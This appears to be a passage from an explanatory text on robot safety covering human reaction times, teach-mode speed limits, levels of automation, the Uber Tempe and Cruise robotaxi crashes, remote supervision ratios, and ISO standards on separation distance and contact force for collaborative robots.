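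Giving the stop button to the person in danger is better than posting a lookout, because that person doesn't have to wait for someone else to react. They still have to notice the danger in time.

### How quickly people stop a robot

If the programmer takes half a second to react, the example robot travels another 1.13 m at full speed. At 0.25 m/s, it travels 0.125 m during the reaction and about 0.03 m afterwards, a total of about 0.16 m. That is short enough to protect someone standing a forearm's length away, if the programmer can realistically react in half a second.

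Sugimoto and colleagues tested this in 1984 by staging a wrong-button accident. People pressed a pendant key that should have raised the arm, and the arm moved towards them instead. Helander and Karwan list the subjects as seven male students, three women and one person described only as "aged". On average, 0.53 seconds passed between the start of the movement and the subject's response. (Accounts of the response differ. Helander and Karwan have the subjects releasing the key, while a conference paper from the same year has them pressing a stop button.)

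Reaction times varied widely. Adding two standard deviations to the average, a common way to allow for slow people, gives 1.42 seconds, so the standard deviation was about 0.45 seconds, almost as large as the average. Some responses must have taken far longer than half a second. A few people who clenched before letting go could have produced this spread, though neither account mentions any.

That conference paper, by Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, breaks the delay into parts:

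T = Tp + Td + Tm

- Tp is the time it takes to perceive the movement. The paper suggests a range from about 0.05 seconds for an obvious movement to 0.3 seconds for one that is barely noticeable.
- Td is the time it takes to decide whether the movement is dangerous.
- Tm is the time it takes to move a hand to the button. It grows with the distance to the button and shrinks with the button's size, following a rule called Fitts's law: Tm = I × log₂(D/S + 0.5), where D is the distance, S is the size of the button and I is a constant between about 0.07 and 0.12 seconds.

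A person takes between 0.15 and 0.26 seconds to move a hand 10 cm to a 2.5 cm stop button. The robot's arm hits the person if the total time to stop it is longer than the distance between them divided by the arm's speed. Etherton (1987), in *Systems Considerations on Robot End Effector Speed as a Risk Factor*, also includes the controller's delay and the braking time in that total.

A person can also get hurt by deciding wrongly, however fast they are. Helander and colleagues borrow a theory of how people pick out a signal from background noise. In this theory, the watcher presses the button only when the evidence of danger passes some threshold, and the best threshold is

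β = (1 − p) / p × g

Here p is the share of movements that are dangerous, and g compares the stakes of judging safe movements with the stakes of judging dangerous ones. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed dangers. The first factor is 9 if one movement in ten is dangerous, and 9,999 if one in 10,000 is. So even a sensible watcher will need much stronger evidence of danger when the robot almost never goes wrong. Pressure to keep the production line moving raises the threshold further, because a false alarm then has worse consequences.

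Helander and colleagues ran a pilot experiment with nine men aged 20 to 60. A robot arm moved back and forth in a straight line at 15, 25, 35 or 45 cm/s, and the men had to hit a button if it went past its usual stopping point. The arm overshot three times in each run of 20 to 30 movements.

In the experiment by Helander and colleagues, the men took about 0.4 seconds to react when the robot arm moved at 15 cm/s, and the arm overran by 6 cm. At 45 cm/s they took about 0.25 seconds, and the arm overran by 10.9 cm. Tripling the speed less than doubled the overrun, probably because a faster overrun is easier to see. But these men knew what to look for, had practised, and had nothing else to do. According to the experimenters' theory, they should also have been unusually ready to press the button, because at least one movement in ten was dangerous. The experimenters called the safety interpretation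 "difficult".

### Where the 25 cm/s limit came from

Three speed limits for teaching were in circulation in the mid-1980s. The table shows how far the example robot would travel at each limit before coming to a stop, given an average and a slow reaction time from Sugimoto's experiment.

| Limit | Who proposed it | Basis | Travel after 0.53 s | Travel after 1.42 s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
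| 14 cm/s | Japan Industrial Safety and Health Association | Sugimoto's experiment | 9 cm | 21 cm |
| 6 inches/s (15 cm/s) | Underwriters Laboratories, a US testing organisation | Industry experience and foreign recommendations | 10 cm | 23 cm |
| 25 cm/s | US robot standard and ISO | None that Helander and Karwan could identify | 16 cm | 39 cm |

The Japanese limit came from a calculation. To see the work properly, a programmer might put their face 20 to 30 cm from the robot. At 14 cm/s, an arm travels just under 20 cm in 1.42 seconds, so almost anyone who tried to stop it would do so in time. The calculation left out the robot's stopping distance, which uses up the small margin at 20 cm.

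At 25 cm/s, the robot would hit a slow person at that distance but not an average one. Helander and Karwan call this limit "clearly arbitrary" and report that members of the American committees behind it recognised this. But the limit had some basis. Etherton suggested 25 cm/s as a speed at which people could recognise a hazard and react to it, and in the pilot experiment, raising the speed from 15 to 25 cm/s added only about 1.5 cm to the average overrun.

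The Japanese limit of 14 cm/s, the only one of the three numbers based on an experiment, was a default, not a maximum. Robots were supposed to switch to it automatically for teaching, but the worker could then raise the speed to as much as 50 cm/s.

### When the person isn't watching

Slowing a robot down can also lead people to stand closer to it. Helander and Karwan describe an experiment by the Japanese researcher Nagamachi, who asked people to stand as close to an approaching arm as they thought safe. At 46 cm/s, the median distance was 19.5 cm. At 14 cm/s it was 1.3 cm, which the arm would cover in less than a tenth of a second. People in a laboratory may trust the experimenter to keep them safe, so the exact distances probably don't apply in a factory. The experiment is still a reason not to assume that a programmer will stay 20 cm away.

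People can also misjudge a robot that has stopped. In another of Nagamachi's experiments, people judged it completely safe to pick up a part from under the arm when it paused for three or four seconds, whatever the robot's speed. Nagamachi thought they should have turned the robot off. Even an experienced operator can find it hard to tell why an arm has stopped.

Later experiments made the watcher's job harder. In *A Robot Safety Experiment Varying Robot Speed and Contrast*, Etherton and Sneckenberger (1988) had nine men aged 20 to 30, none of whom worked with robots, stop a robot that unexpectedly went past its normal stopping point. The experimenters measured how far the arm ran on and recorded how often someone failed to respond at all. These misses need a separate count because an average reaction time covers only the people who reacted.

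In *A study of human performance*, Beauchamp (1989) tested five students and four industrial workers who did another task while watching the robot. This is closer to real programming, in which the person may be looking at the weld or the pendant rather than at the robot's elbow. The arm moved further before they stopped it when the other task was more demanding, when the light was very dim, and when the unexpected movement began at the edge of their field of view. Beauchamp recommended a limit of 17 cm/s for work near robots without deadman switches.

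A lower speed limit gives people more time to react, but the arm is still strong. *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots* (Gleirscher, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes being struck by a robot from being trapped between it and something fixed, which can happen during teaching as well as in normal operation. The die-cast operator who died in 1984 was trapped this way.

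These experiments were small, and most of the subjects were young men who knew that something was about to go wrong. Real programmers, who don't get that warning, are unlikely to do better. A person with a stop button is enough protection only when the robot is slow and the person is watching it. At full speed, the example robot would travel about 2.5 m before one of Sugimoto's slower subjects brought it to rest.

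## Supervising a robot from a distance

Some materials are too dangerous for anyone to stand beside. In the late 1940s, Raymond Goertz and his colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, built manipulators for handling radioactive material from behind a thick shielding wall. The operator looked through a window and held a pair of handles. A mechanical linkage carried each hand movement over the wall to a matching pair of arms on the other side. It also carried resistance back, so the operator could feel the grip close on a flask. In the 1950s, the group replaced the linkage with electric motors. The two halves then needed only a cable between them, so they could be much further apart.

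The wall protected the operator as a fence protects a passer-by. The arms had no program, so they couldn't start moving on their own. But the operator had to control every movement, so each pair of arms needed one person's full attention.

### Giving the fast work to a computer

In the 1960s, engineers wanted to control robot arms on the Moon from Earth, but a radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to get there and back. William Ferrell, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that people cope with such a delay by moving the arm a little, stopping, and waiting to see what happened, which works but is very slow.

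Much shorter delays matter when a remote person is supposed to stop a robot. If the example robot's supervisor sits in another city, the video might take 0.2 seconds to arrive and the stop command 0.1 seconds to travel back. At 1.5 m/s, the arm moves an extra 0.45 m during those 0.3 seconds. With half a second for the supervisor to react, it travels a total of almost 1.6 m before it stops.

In 1967, Ferrell and his colleague Thomas Sheridan proposed supervisory control, in which a person sets a goal, such as "pick up that rock", and a computer next to the arm carries it out. Many times a second, the computer measures where the arm is, compares that with where it should be, and corrects any difference. The delay then slows only the exchange between the person and the computer. Sheridan later listed the person's remaining jobs as planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening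 when something goes wrong, and learning from the result.

The important change for safety is that the arm now moves without a person guiding it. Goertz's operators could hardly fail to pay attention, because the arms stopped when their hands did. A supervised robot keeps working even if its supervisor looks away.

### Approving, vetoing and being on call

Sheridan and William Verplank set out ten levels of automation in a 1978 report on undersea robots. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published the best-known version in 2000:

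| Level | What the computer does |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Nothing: the person makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows them down to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
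| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only when its program calls for it |
| 10 | Acts without involving the person at all |

The 2000 paper added that a machine can have different levels of automation for different parts of a job: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. This is important for remote robots because even an operator who approves every action may rely on software to choose which camera picture to show and to label the objects in it. If the labels are wrong, the operator may approve the wrong action.

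At level 5, the robot waits for a yes. A supervisor who has gone for coffee costs the owner some time, but the robot does nothing dangerous in the meantime, provided that standing still is safe. (People can also get into the habit of approving everything, which defeats the purpose.)

Level 6 reverses the effect of inattention, because the robot now goes ahead unless the supervisor objects. A person sitting in a self-driving test car, ready to grab the wheel, is in much the same position, except that the car gives no notice of what it is about to do.

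A supervisor can also be on call. The robot works alone until its software encounters a situation it can't handle, then alerts the supervisor. This arrangement has no fixed place on the scale, because the robot runs at a high level of autonomy most of the time and drops to a lower one when it sends an alert. It is by far the cheapest arrangement, since one person can cover many robots, but it protects people only if the software can detect when it needs help.

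### Bainbridge's argument against relying on a monitor

The case for keeping a person involved is that people recognise situations nobody programmed for. For example, the software in a car that Uber tested in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 made no allowance for pedestrians who cross the road away from a crosswalk, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Any driver knows that people do this. Uber trained its human operators to expect it, and they told investigators that they occasionally saw it happen.

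Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why this sort of knowledge may not help. Her 1983 paper, "Ironies of Automation", was about control rooms in chemical plants and similar facilities, but its argument also applies to supervising robots. Designers automate a job because they think people do it unreliably. They then leave people the tasks they couldn't automate, including taking over when the automation fails.

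Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who only monitors a machine gradually becomes a beginner again. Operators also learn how a process behaves by controlling it, so a new generation that has only ever watched may never learn. When the automation fails, the situation is probably unusual and demands more skill than normal work did. If the computer makes decisions faster than a person can follow, or uses more information than a person can, the operator can't check those decisions as they happen. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators step in so rarely.

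She also argued that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching for long when almost nothing happens. Her evidence dated from the Second World War, when Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed submarines. In his experiment, a pointer moved one small step each second round a blank dial and occasionally made a double step. Volunteers watched for two hours and pressed a key whenever they saw a double step. They missed about 16% in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in the second. Their performance roughly levelled off after that.

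Unlike Mackworth's volunteers, the people in a 1993 study by Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had a machine to rely on. They steered and managed fuel by hand in a simplified flight simulator while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. They caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four fifths when it kept switching between high and low. People watched more closely when they had reason to doubt the system. In a second experiment, people who had only the gauges to watch did well, which suggests that competing tasks cause much of the problem.

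The NTSB reviewed this research after the Tempe crash and also cited work on air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. It wrote that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation and noted that they are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's own driving system hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a four-lane stretch of road. The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h). A 44-year-old operator sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road with her hands near the wheel and her foot near the brake, and to take over in an emergency.

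| Seconds before impact | Driving software | Operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian about 350 feet (107 m) away and labels her a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches the label between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Changes the label to "bicycle" | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Changes it to "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around | Looking down |
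| 1.2 | Changes it back to "bicycle", now directly ahead; registers an emergency and holds off braking for one second | Looking down, with no alert |
| 1 | Still holding off | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins a gentle slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel, at 39 mph |
| 0.7 after | | Brakes |

Each time the software changed the pedestrian's label, it discarded the record of where she had been. It therefore kept treating her as a new object, often a stationary one, and never detected that she was walking into the car's path.

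The operator could have seen the pedestrian. Investigators found that the street lights were bright enough and that nothing blocked the view. They allowed for the car coming out of a bend, where drivers don't usually look far to the side, and calculated that an attentive person would have had between two and four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start braking. This estimate looks cautious, because at the braking rate the police measured, a car at 44 mph stops in about 21 m, which it would otherwise cover in just over a second. The operator left herself only one second to respond. Even Sugimoto's slower subjects, who took 1.42 seconds at a pendant to respond to a robot arm, would have reacted within the two seconds that the investigators gave as a minimum.

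She had been streaming a television show throughout the trip and spent about a third of the driving time looking down. This makes Tempe an imperfect test of Bainbridge's argument. The NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of complacency, but Mackworth's volunteers missed signals they were trying to see, which is a different kind of failure from putting on a show. The circumstances still fit the argument, because she had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. On the first loop that evening, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road without incident.

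About 19 minutes before the crash, the system sounded an alert because it was disengaging, and the operator took control three seconds later. She could respond to an alert reasonably quickly, but in the emergency the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so they designed the software to wait a second for the hazard to clear or for the operator to act. The software gave the operator no signal that it was waiting. If braking within the system's limit still couldn't prevent a crash, the car didn't brake hard even to reduce the impact. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during autonomous driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, the factory system avoided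 the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

So only the operator could still stop the car in time, and Uber had weakened that protection too. Five months earlier, it had gone from two people in each car to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors said they rarely looked at the recordings. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight and risk assessment as contributing factors. The findings about Uber are more useful to anyone designing a robot, because it is much easier to predict that some operators will stop watching than to predict which ones will.

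When Uber resumed testing that December, it put a second person back in the car, installed a camera that raised an alarm if the driver looked away for several seconds, and left Volvo's emergency braking on.

### San Francisco, October 2023

The robotaxi company Cruise, which General Motors controlled, had no human supervisor in its cars and nobody watching each car remotely. Contractors in Arizona, at least 700 miles away, connected to a car when something happened. Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering firm Exponent to investigate the events of the night of 2 October 2023, and filed both reports with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), by a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who specialises in the safety of self-driving cars, merges the timelines from the two reports.

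A human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. Counting from the moment the Cruise car touched her:

- At 0 seconds, the car hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h). Its software wrongly recorded a collision with the side of the car.
- At 0.23 seconds, the left front wheel ran over her.
- At 1.78 seconds, the car stopped with her underneath.
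- At 1.83 seconds, it set off again to pull over, dragging her.
- At 3.8 seconds, a rear wheel began to slip because her body was resisting it.
- Within 5 seconds, the remote staff had a live connection to the car's video and sound.
- At 5.8 seconds, the software registered the mismatch in wheel speeds as a fault and began to bring the car to a stop.
- At 8.8 seconds, the car came to rest, about 20 feet (6 m) from where it had first stopped.

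A remote supervisor had almost no chance of preventing the first impact. Exponent calculated that the car would have had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds beforehand, just as the pedestrian landed in its lane, and that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have avoided her. Koopman is more critical of the software, which had tracked her into the path of the Nissan. Almost five seconds before the impact, its predictions were consistent with the Nissan hitting her, but it had no function for anticipating a collision between two other road users.

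Supervision might have helped with the dragging. The car stood still for a twentieth of a second, far too short for anyone to act. If the Arizona staff connected at 5 seconds and took 1.5 seconds to react, which is Exponent's figure for most drivers facing an obvious hazard, they would have sent their stop command at 6.5 seconds, when the car was already slowing down. Someone who had been watching live from the start and pressed the button on seeing the first impact might have sent the command a third of a second before the car moved again, minus the network delay.

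It is unclear what the staff saw. Soon after the collision, the car sent them a three-second video of it. In notes from Cruise's internal review, one of them recalled seeing a person flung onto the bonnet and hearing bumps, and another said the car was "already pulling over to the side". Koopman takes this to mean that they connected partway through the manoeuvre. But Cruise's chief operating officer wrote, in a message that the programmer Dan Luu copied into notes on the investigation, that the car had moved one to two lengths before they connected. On either account, they were too late to do much. Quinn Emanuel couldn't establish what they saw (Fortune, 2024), because one of the two workers declined an interview and the other didn't reply.

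Koopman argues that the car should have needed permission from the remote staff before it moved again. The staff would then have had to approve the move instead of just being on call, and they could have taken as long as they liked to look at the pictures. The left-hand camera showed the pedestrian's lower legs the whole time. When a car has just hit something it can't identify, blocking a lane is better than moving. The software tried to pull over after a minor collision because a car stopped in traffic is also a hazard, and Cruise's cars already had a bad name in the city for blocking roads and emergency crews. This car was already in the outermost lane and had no lane to clear, but an error in its map kept the software from accepting the spot.

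The on-call arrangement failed here because the software registered no uncertainty. It misidentified what had happened, and its programmed response to that kind of event was to pull over. A routine check for faulty wheels finally stopped the car, which might otherwise have gone on for up to 100 feet.

A manager who had looked at the remote centre's data sent Cruise's wider response team the first message about the dragging at 3:45 the next morning, more than six hours after the crash. California suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars on 24 October, accusing the company of withholding information about the dragging. In November, according to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Cruise recalled its software because it could make a car pull over after a collision when the car should have stayed where it was.

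### How many cars one person can cover

Robotaxi companies have kept the on-call arrangement because it lets one person cover several cars. If a car needs help for a fraction *f* of the time, one person can cover at most 1/*f* cars. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, said in November 2023 that its cars were getting remote help 2% to 4% of the time, which gives a ceiling of 25 to 50 cars per person. Cruise told the broadcaster CNBC that it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars.

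Remote supervisors need spare capacity because calls for help overlap. Suppose one person covers 20 cars and each needs help 3% of the time, independently of the others. When a car calls, the chance that at least one of the other 19 is already being helped is 1 − 0.97¹⁹, or about 44%. Companies reduce these delays by pooling their staff, so that a call goes to whoever is free. Pooling works less well when many cars get stuck for the same reason, such as a power cut that turns off a district's traffic lights.

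Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless cars, told a US senator in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any one time for about 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. Some of them work in the Philippines. Waymo says the assistants don't drive the cars. When a car's software can't interpret something, such as a road closure, it sends pictures and a question to an assistant, who answers it or suggests a path. The software stays in control and can reject the suggestion.

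A Waymo assistant has a much more modest job than the one Uber gave its operator in Tempe. The assistant gets the car out of situations in which it has already stopped or slowed down, so a delay of several seconds usually does no harm. This job makes better use of what people are good at, and it addresses Bainbridge's point about attention because the assistant answers questions instead of waiting for something to happen. But nobody expects the assistant to prevent a crash that is two seconds away, so the car has to deal with every emergency alone.

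Regulators differ on how much supervision they want:

- China's transport ministry issued guidelines in late 2023 that call for at least one remote safety officer for every three fully driverless taxis.
- Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch the vehicle off and who approves manoeuvres that it proposes when it can't continue by itself. The law sets no maximum number of vehicles per person.
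- California requires companies that test driverless cars to monitor them and keep a communication link with a remote operator. A state law that took effect in July 2026 adds a voice link through which emergency crews at the scene can reach one. California doesn't set a ratio either.

A ratio of cars to supervisors is simple to check, but it is a crude measure of safety. Nobody can watch three cars closely enough to catch every two-second emergency, and if the cars only call for help when they are stuck, one person could handle far more than three. A limit on how long a car may wait for an answer, or a list of actions that need approval, would more directly address what went wrong in San Francisco.

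### Robots in offices and homes

Robot arms on wheels raise the same staffing problem indoors. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google DeepMind sent robots around four office buildings for seven months to gather training data, with more than 20 running at once at peak times. A language model proposed tasks based on a description of what each robot could see, then chose how to attempt them. It could assign a task to a ready-made program, a learned controller or a person steering the robot by remote control, or it could reject the task.

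The supervision rules were stricter than those for robotaxis. Each robot had to be in direct sight of at least one person, unless a barrier closed off the area where the robots worked. One person watched three to five mobile robots or up to eight stationary ones. Each robot had a physical emergency-stop button and paused automatically if the force on its joints passed a limit. The staff also removed objects that a robot couldn't safely handle, and whoever steered a robot first checked that the proposed task made sense.

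The researchers would leave the robots without a person in the room only if there was a fence. Their results help explain this caution. Over about 77,000 attempts, the ready-made program succeeded 21% of the time and the learned controller just under 5%. People steering by remote control succeeded 82% of the time, even though the language model was told to find them harder and more varied tasks. A failed attempt isn't necessarily dangerous, but a robot that fails 19 times out of 20 does many things that nobody planned.

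The weak point was that the same people both watched the robots and steered them. A supervisor in charge of three robots might steer one of them for up to a third of the attempts, leaving little attention for the other two. Even with the line-of-sight rule, which ensured that somebody could see every robot, a robot might go unwatched. Ahn and colleagues report no injuries, and their robots were slow-moving research machines instructed to avoid tasks involving people.

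Companies that sell humanoid (roughly human-shaped) robots also use remote operators, and haven't always made this obvious. At a Tesla event in October 2024, people remotely controlled much of what the company's Optimus robots did as they served drinks and mingled with guests. The Norwegian-American company 1X was more open when it began taking orders for its $20,000 home robot, NEO, in October 2025. If NEO doesn't know how to do a chore, the owner can book a session in which a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset sees through the robot's cameras and moves its arms. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried NEO before the launch, a person controlled it for every task.

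Factory and warehouse humanoids can rely less on remote operators because they repeat a few tasks in a place arranged for them. Agility Robotics' Digit began moving plastic crates at a Georgia warehouse in 2024 without a person steering it, but in an area separated from the staff. Few companies publish how often a person takes over, and polished videos don't reliably show it, so it is hard to say how much of the work humanoids do by themselves.

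Someone operating a home robot remotely works much as Goertz's operators did, but no wall separates the robot from other people, and the operator can't see what the cameras miss, such as a toddler behind the robot's legs. Software can correct some of the operator's commands before they reach the motors. 1X also made NEO light, at about 30 kg, and gave it a soft covering so that it would do less damage if it bumped into someone.

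## Robots that share space with people: limits on distance, speed and force

Factories wanted robots without fences long before anyone sold a humanoid for the home. One reason was floor space, which came up in interviews that Sanneman, Fourie and Shah (2020) conducted for *The State of Industrial Robotics* with European robot makers, research institutes and large manufacturers that use robots. An arm that reaches 0.8 m sweeps about 2 m² of floor. A square fence set half a metre beyond its reach encloses almost 7 m², and nobody can use that space for anything else while the robot is running.

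A fence also splits jobs that need both a person and a machine. A robot can hold a heavy part precisely in place all day, but it is bad at threading a floppy cable behind that part or feeling a connector click into place. With a fence in between, the part has to leave the cell, sit until a person can work on it, and perhaps go back in.

Mobile robots make fences even less practical. Interviewees mentioned driverless vehicles that carry parts between workstations in seven of the nine interviews, and all three product manufacturers were already using them in production. A fence around such a vehicle would have to enclose its whole route, including aisles where people walk.

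### From passive cobots to light arms

In 1994, General Motors, which had put the first Unimate to work in 1961, began looking for ways to make robot-like equipment safe enough to work alongside people. Edward Colgate and Michael Peshkin, engineers at Northwestern University, designed a machine with no motor to drive it along. A colleague suggested the name "cobot", for collaborative robot.

The simplest cobot stood on a single wheel. A person pushed it, and a computer only steered the wheel. In open space, the computer turned the wheel to follow the push. At the edge of the permitted area, it turned the wheel parallel to the edge, so pushing harder only moved the cobot along it. This is useful for jobs like taking the door off a newly painted car body, where the worker pushes and the machine keeps the door on a path that won't scratch the paint. Because the computer couldn't drive the wheel,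 a software fault could steer the cobot the wrong way but couldn't set it moving toward anyone.

Later cobots had some power of their own, but the arms now called cobots came largely from other research. Engineers at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, built light arms with a sensor in each joint to measure torque, or turning force. The German robot maker KUKA turned this work into commercial products. The Danish company Universal Robots sold its first arm in 2008. The arm weighed about 18 kg and could lift 5 kg, whereas the first Unimate weighed more than a ton.

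Many of these arms can detect a collision without any sensor on their surface. The controller calculates how much torque each joint should need for the planned movement and compares that with the torque it measures, or estimates from the motor current. If the difference exceeds a set threshold, the arm has probably hit something, so it stops or backs away. A lower threshold reduces how hard the arm can push before it reacts, but causes more false alarms.

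Collaborative robots were attractive for more than their safety. Companies told Sanneman and colleagues that interest in these robots revived in about 2010, partly because people expected them to be easy to program. One robot maker attributed the success of light arms to easy programming and low cost.

### Four ways to share a workspace

ISO's robot standards describe four ways for a robot and a person to share a workspace. Most of the technical detail is in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification that ISO largely merged into its main robot standard in 2025.

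In a monitored stop, the robot halts when someone enters the shared area. It stays still with its power on, and a safety circuit checks that it isn't moving. Once the person leaves, the robot can resume by itself, so workers don't have to press a restart button every time they collect a part.

In hand guiding, a person moves the arm by pushing or pulling it, usually by a handle near the tool. The motors carry the weight, and the arm does not move on its own. This suits jobs such as lifting a heavy seat into a car. *Safety of human-robot interaction through tactile sensors and peripersonal space representations* (Švarný and Hoffmann, 2018) points out that neither of these two modes lets the robot and the person move independently at the same time.

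Speed and separation monitoring lets the robot keep working while people walk nearby, as long as it can always stop before anyone reaches it. Power and force limiting lets the robot touch people, but only within set limits on force and pressure. An application can combine modes, for example by running an arm fast when nobody is near and gently when somebody is.

### Keeping enough distance to stop

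For speed and separation monitoring, the robot's control system needs to know how close a person may come before it has to act. Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019), in *Safe physical HRI*, set out the formula from the specification:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S_h is how far the person travels before the robot has stopped. It covers both the delay and the braking time.
- S_r is how far the robot travels during the delay, before it starts to brake.
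- S_s is the braking distance.
- C is the allowance for a reaching hand or arm, as in the light-curtain rule.
- Z_d is the possible error in the person's measured position.
- Z_r is the possible error in the robot's own position, which is usually tiny. Svarny and colleagues used 0.1 mm.

Unlike the light-curtain rule, this formula adds the robot's travel to the person's, because the two may be heading straight for each other.

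The table gives the first three terms for the example robot, with a delay of 0.1 s, braking at 5 m/s² and a person walking at 1.6 m/s.

| Robot's speed | Time to stop | Person's travel | Robot's travel during delay | Braking distance | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.4 s | 0.64 m | 0.15 m | 0.225 m | 1.02 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.3 s | 0.48 m | 0.10 m | 0.10 m | 0.68 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.2 s | 0.32 m | 0.05 m | 0.025 m | 0.40 m |
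| 0.25 m/s | 0.15 s | 0.24 m | 0.025 m | 0.006 m | 0.27 m |

Slowing the arm from 1.5 to 0.5 m/s lets a person come more than 60 cm closer. Slowing it further helps less, because most of the remaining distance allows for the person's own movement. Even an arm that was barely moving would need a separation of 0.16 m, the distance a person walks during the 0.1 s delay. At low speeds, a faster sensor therefore reduces the required distance more than better brakes do.

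Removing a robot's fence doesn't always save floor space. Svarny and colleagues calculated a separation distance of 1.17 m for a light KUKA arm that moved at up to 1 m/s and took 0.43 s to brake. If the sensor measures only how far people are from the robot's base, the arm's reach of 0.8 m has to be added, for a total of 1.97 m. A circle of that radius covers about 12 m², more than the fenced cell described above. However, people can walk through this area whenever they need to, and the robot slows or stops when they do.

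The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested an early version of the formula while ISO was still drafting the specification. *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues, 2012) describes how the team pushed a wheeled mannequin towards a robot that was moving back and forth. Two laser scanners about 40 cm above the floor tracked the mannequin's legs.

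With the robot moving at only 0.5 m/s, the formula required a distance of 2.15 m. Much of that came from a delay of 0.41 s, which the team had not tried to shorten, and from an assumed human speed of 2 m/s. Another 0.9 m was a margin for the person's size and position. In other trials, the system used measured speeds instead of worst-case ones. The robot stopped in time at 0.5 and 1 m/s, but at 2 m/s it was still moving when the mannequin reached the minimum distance. Szabo and colleagues suggest that errors in the mannequin's measured position may explain this. If so, the result shows why the formula needs its error terms and why engineers should test a system at its highest operating speed.

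### What happens when a robot hits someone

Before anyone could let robots touch people, they needed to know how badly a robot could hurt someone. Sami Haddadin, Alin Albu-Schäffer and Gerd Hirzinger at DLR used a method from the car industry. From 2007, they published tests in which a light robot arm struck a crash-test dummy at up to 2 m/s. The readings from the dummy's head were far below the levels that car testers associate with serious injury.

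They also tested industrial robots, the largest weighing more than two tonnes. The risk of a serious head injury stayed low as long as the head was free to move, because a head weighs only about 4.5 kg and even a light arm knocks it away. Beyond a certain point, a heavier arm can't transfer much more energy to it in a brief impact.

The result is weak evidence about other injuries. Haddadin and colleagues found that a heavy robot could still break bones in the face, and that a blow is much more dangerous when the head or chest is against a wall and can't move away. A heavy robot can then crush someone even at a moderate speed, and it may keep pushing after the impact, as happened to the die-cast operator in Michigan.

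### Measuring where pain begins

ISO/TS 15066 bases its contact limits on pain instead of injury. *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons. Nobody had accurate data on the forces that cause mild injuries, because researchers can't ethically injure people to collect it. Pain also generally starts before injury, so a limit based on pain should prevent injury too.

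Some of the limits come from a study at the University of Mainz, in which researchers slowly pressed a small, fairly hard-edged metal block against 100 people at 29 places on the body. The limits for impacts and for contact with blunt surfaces came instead from a review of older literature, and ISO treated them as preliminary, according to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022).

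Behrens and colleagues set out to replace these estimates with measurements. They tested 112 people at 28 places on the body, and nobody was injured. They left out the neck muscle because doctors feared that a blow there might damage nerves. To test slow pinching, an operator turned a crank that pushed a block or a foam disc against the skin at 1 mm per second, and the subject pressed a switch when the pressure became slightly painful. To test impacts, a pendulum weighing 6.5 or 16.5 kg struck the subject a little faster each time until the subject said "stop". Subjects wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds through headphones so that they wouldn't tense up before a blow.

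Based on their tests, Behrens and colleagues proposed a limit of 110 N for an impact on the breastbone with a blunt object. ISO/TS 15066 allows about two and a half times as much, 280 N, for a brief impact on the chest, and 140 N for sustained pressure.

Even at the lower limit, most people would feel at least slight pain from a contact. Behrens and colleagues used the 75th percentile of the pain thresholds, as the specification does for its pressure limits, and three quarters of people have a threshold at or below that value.

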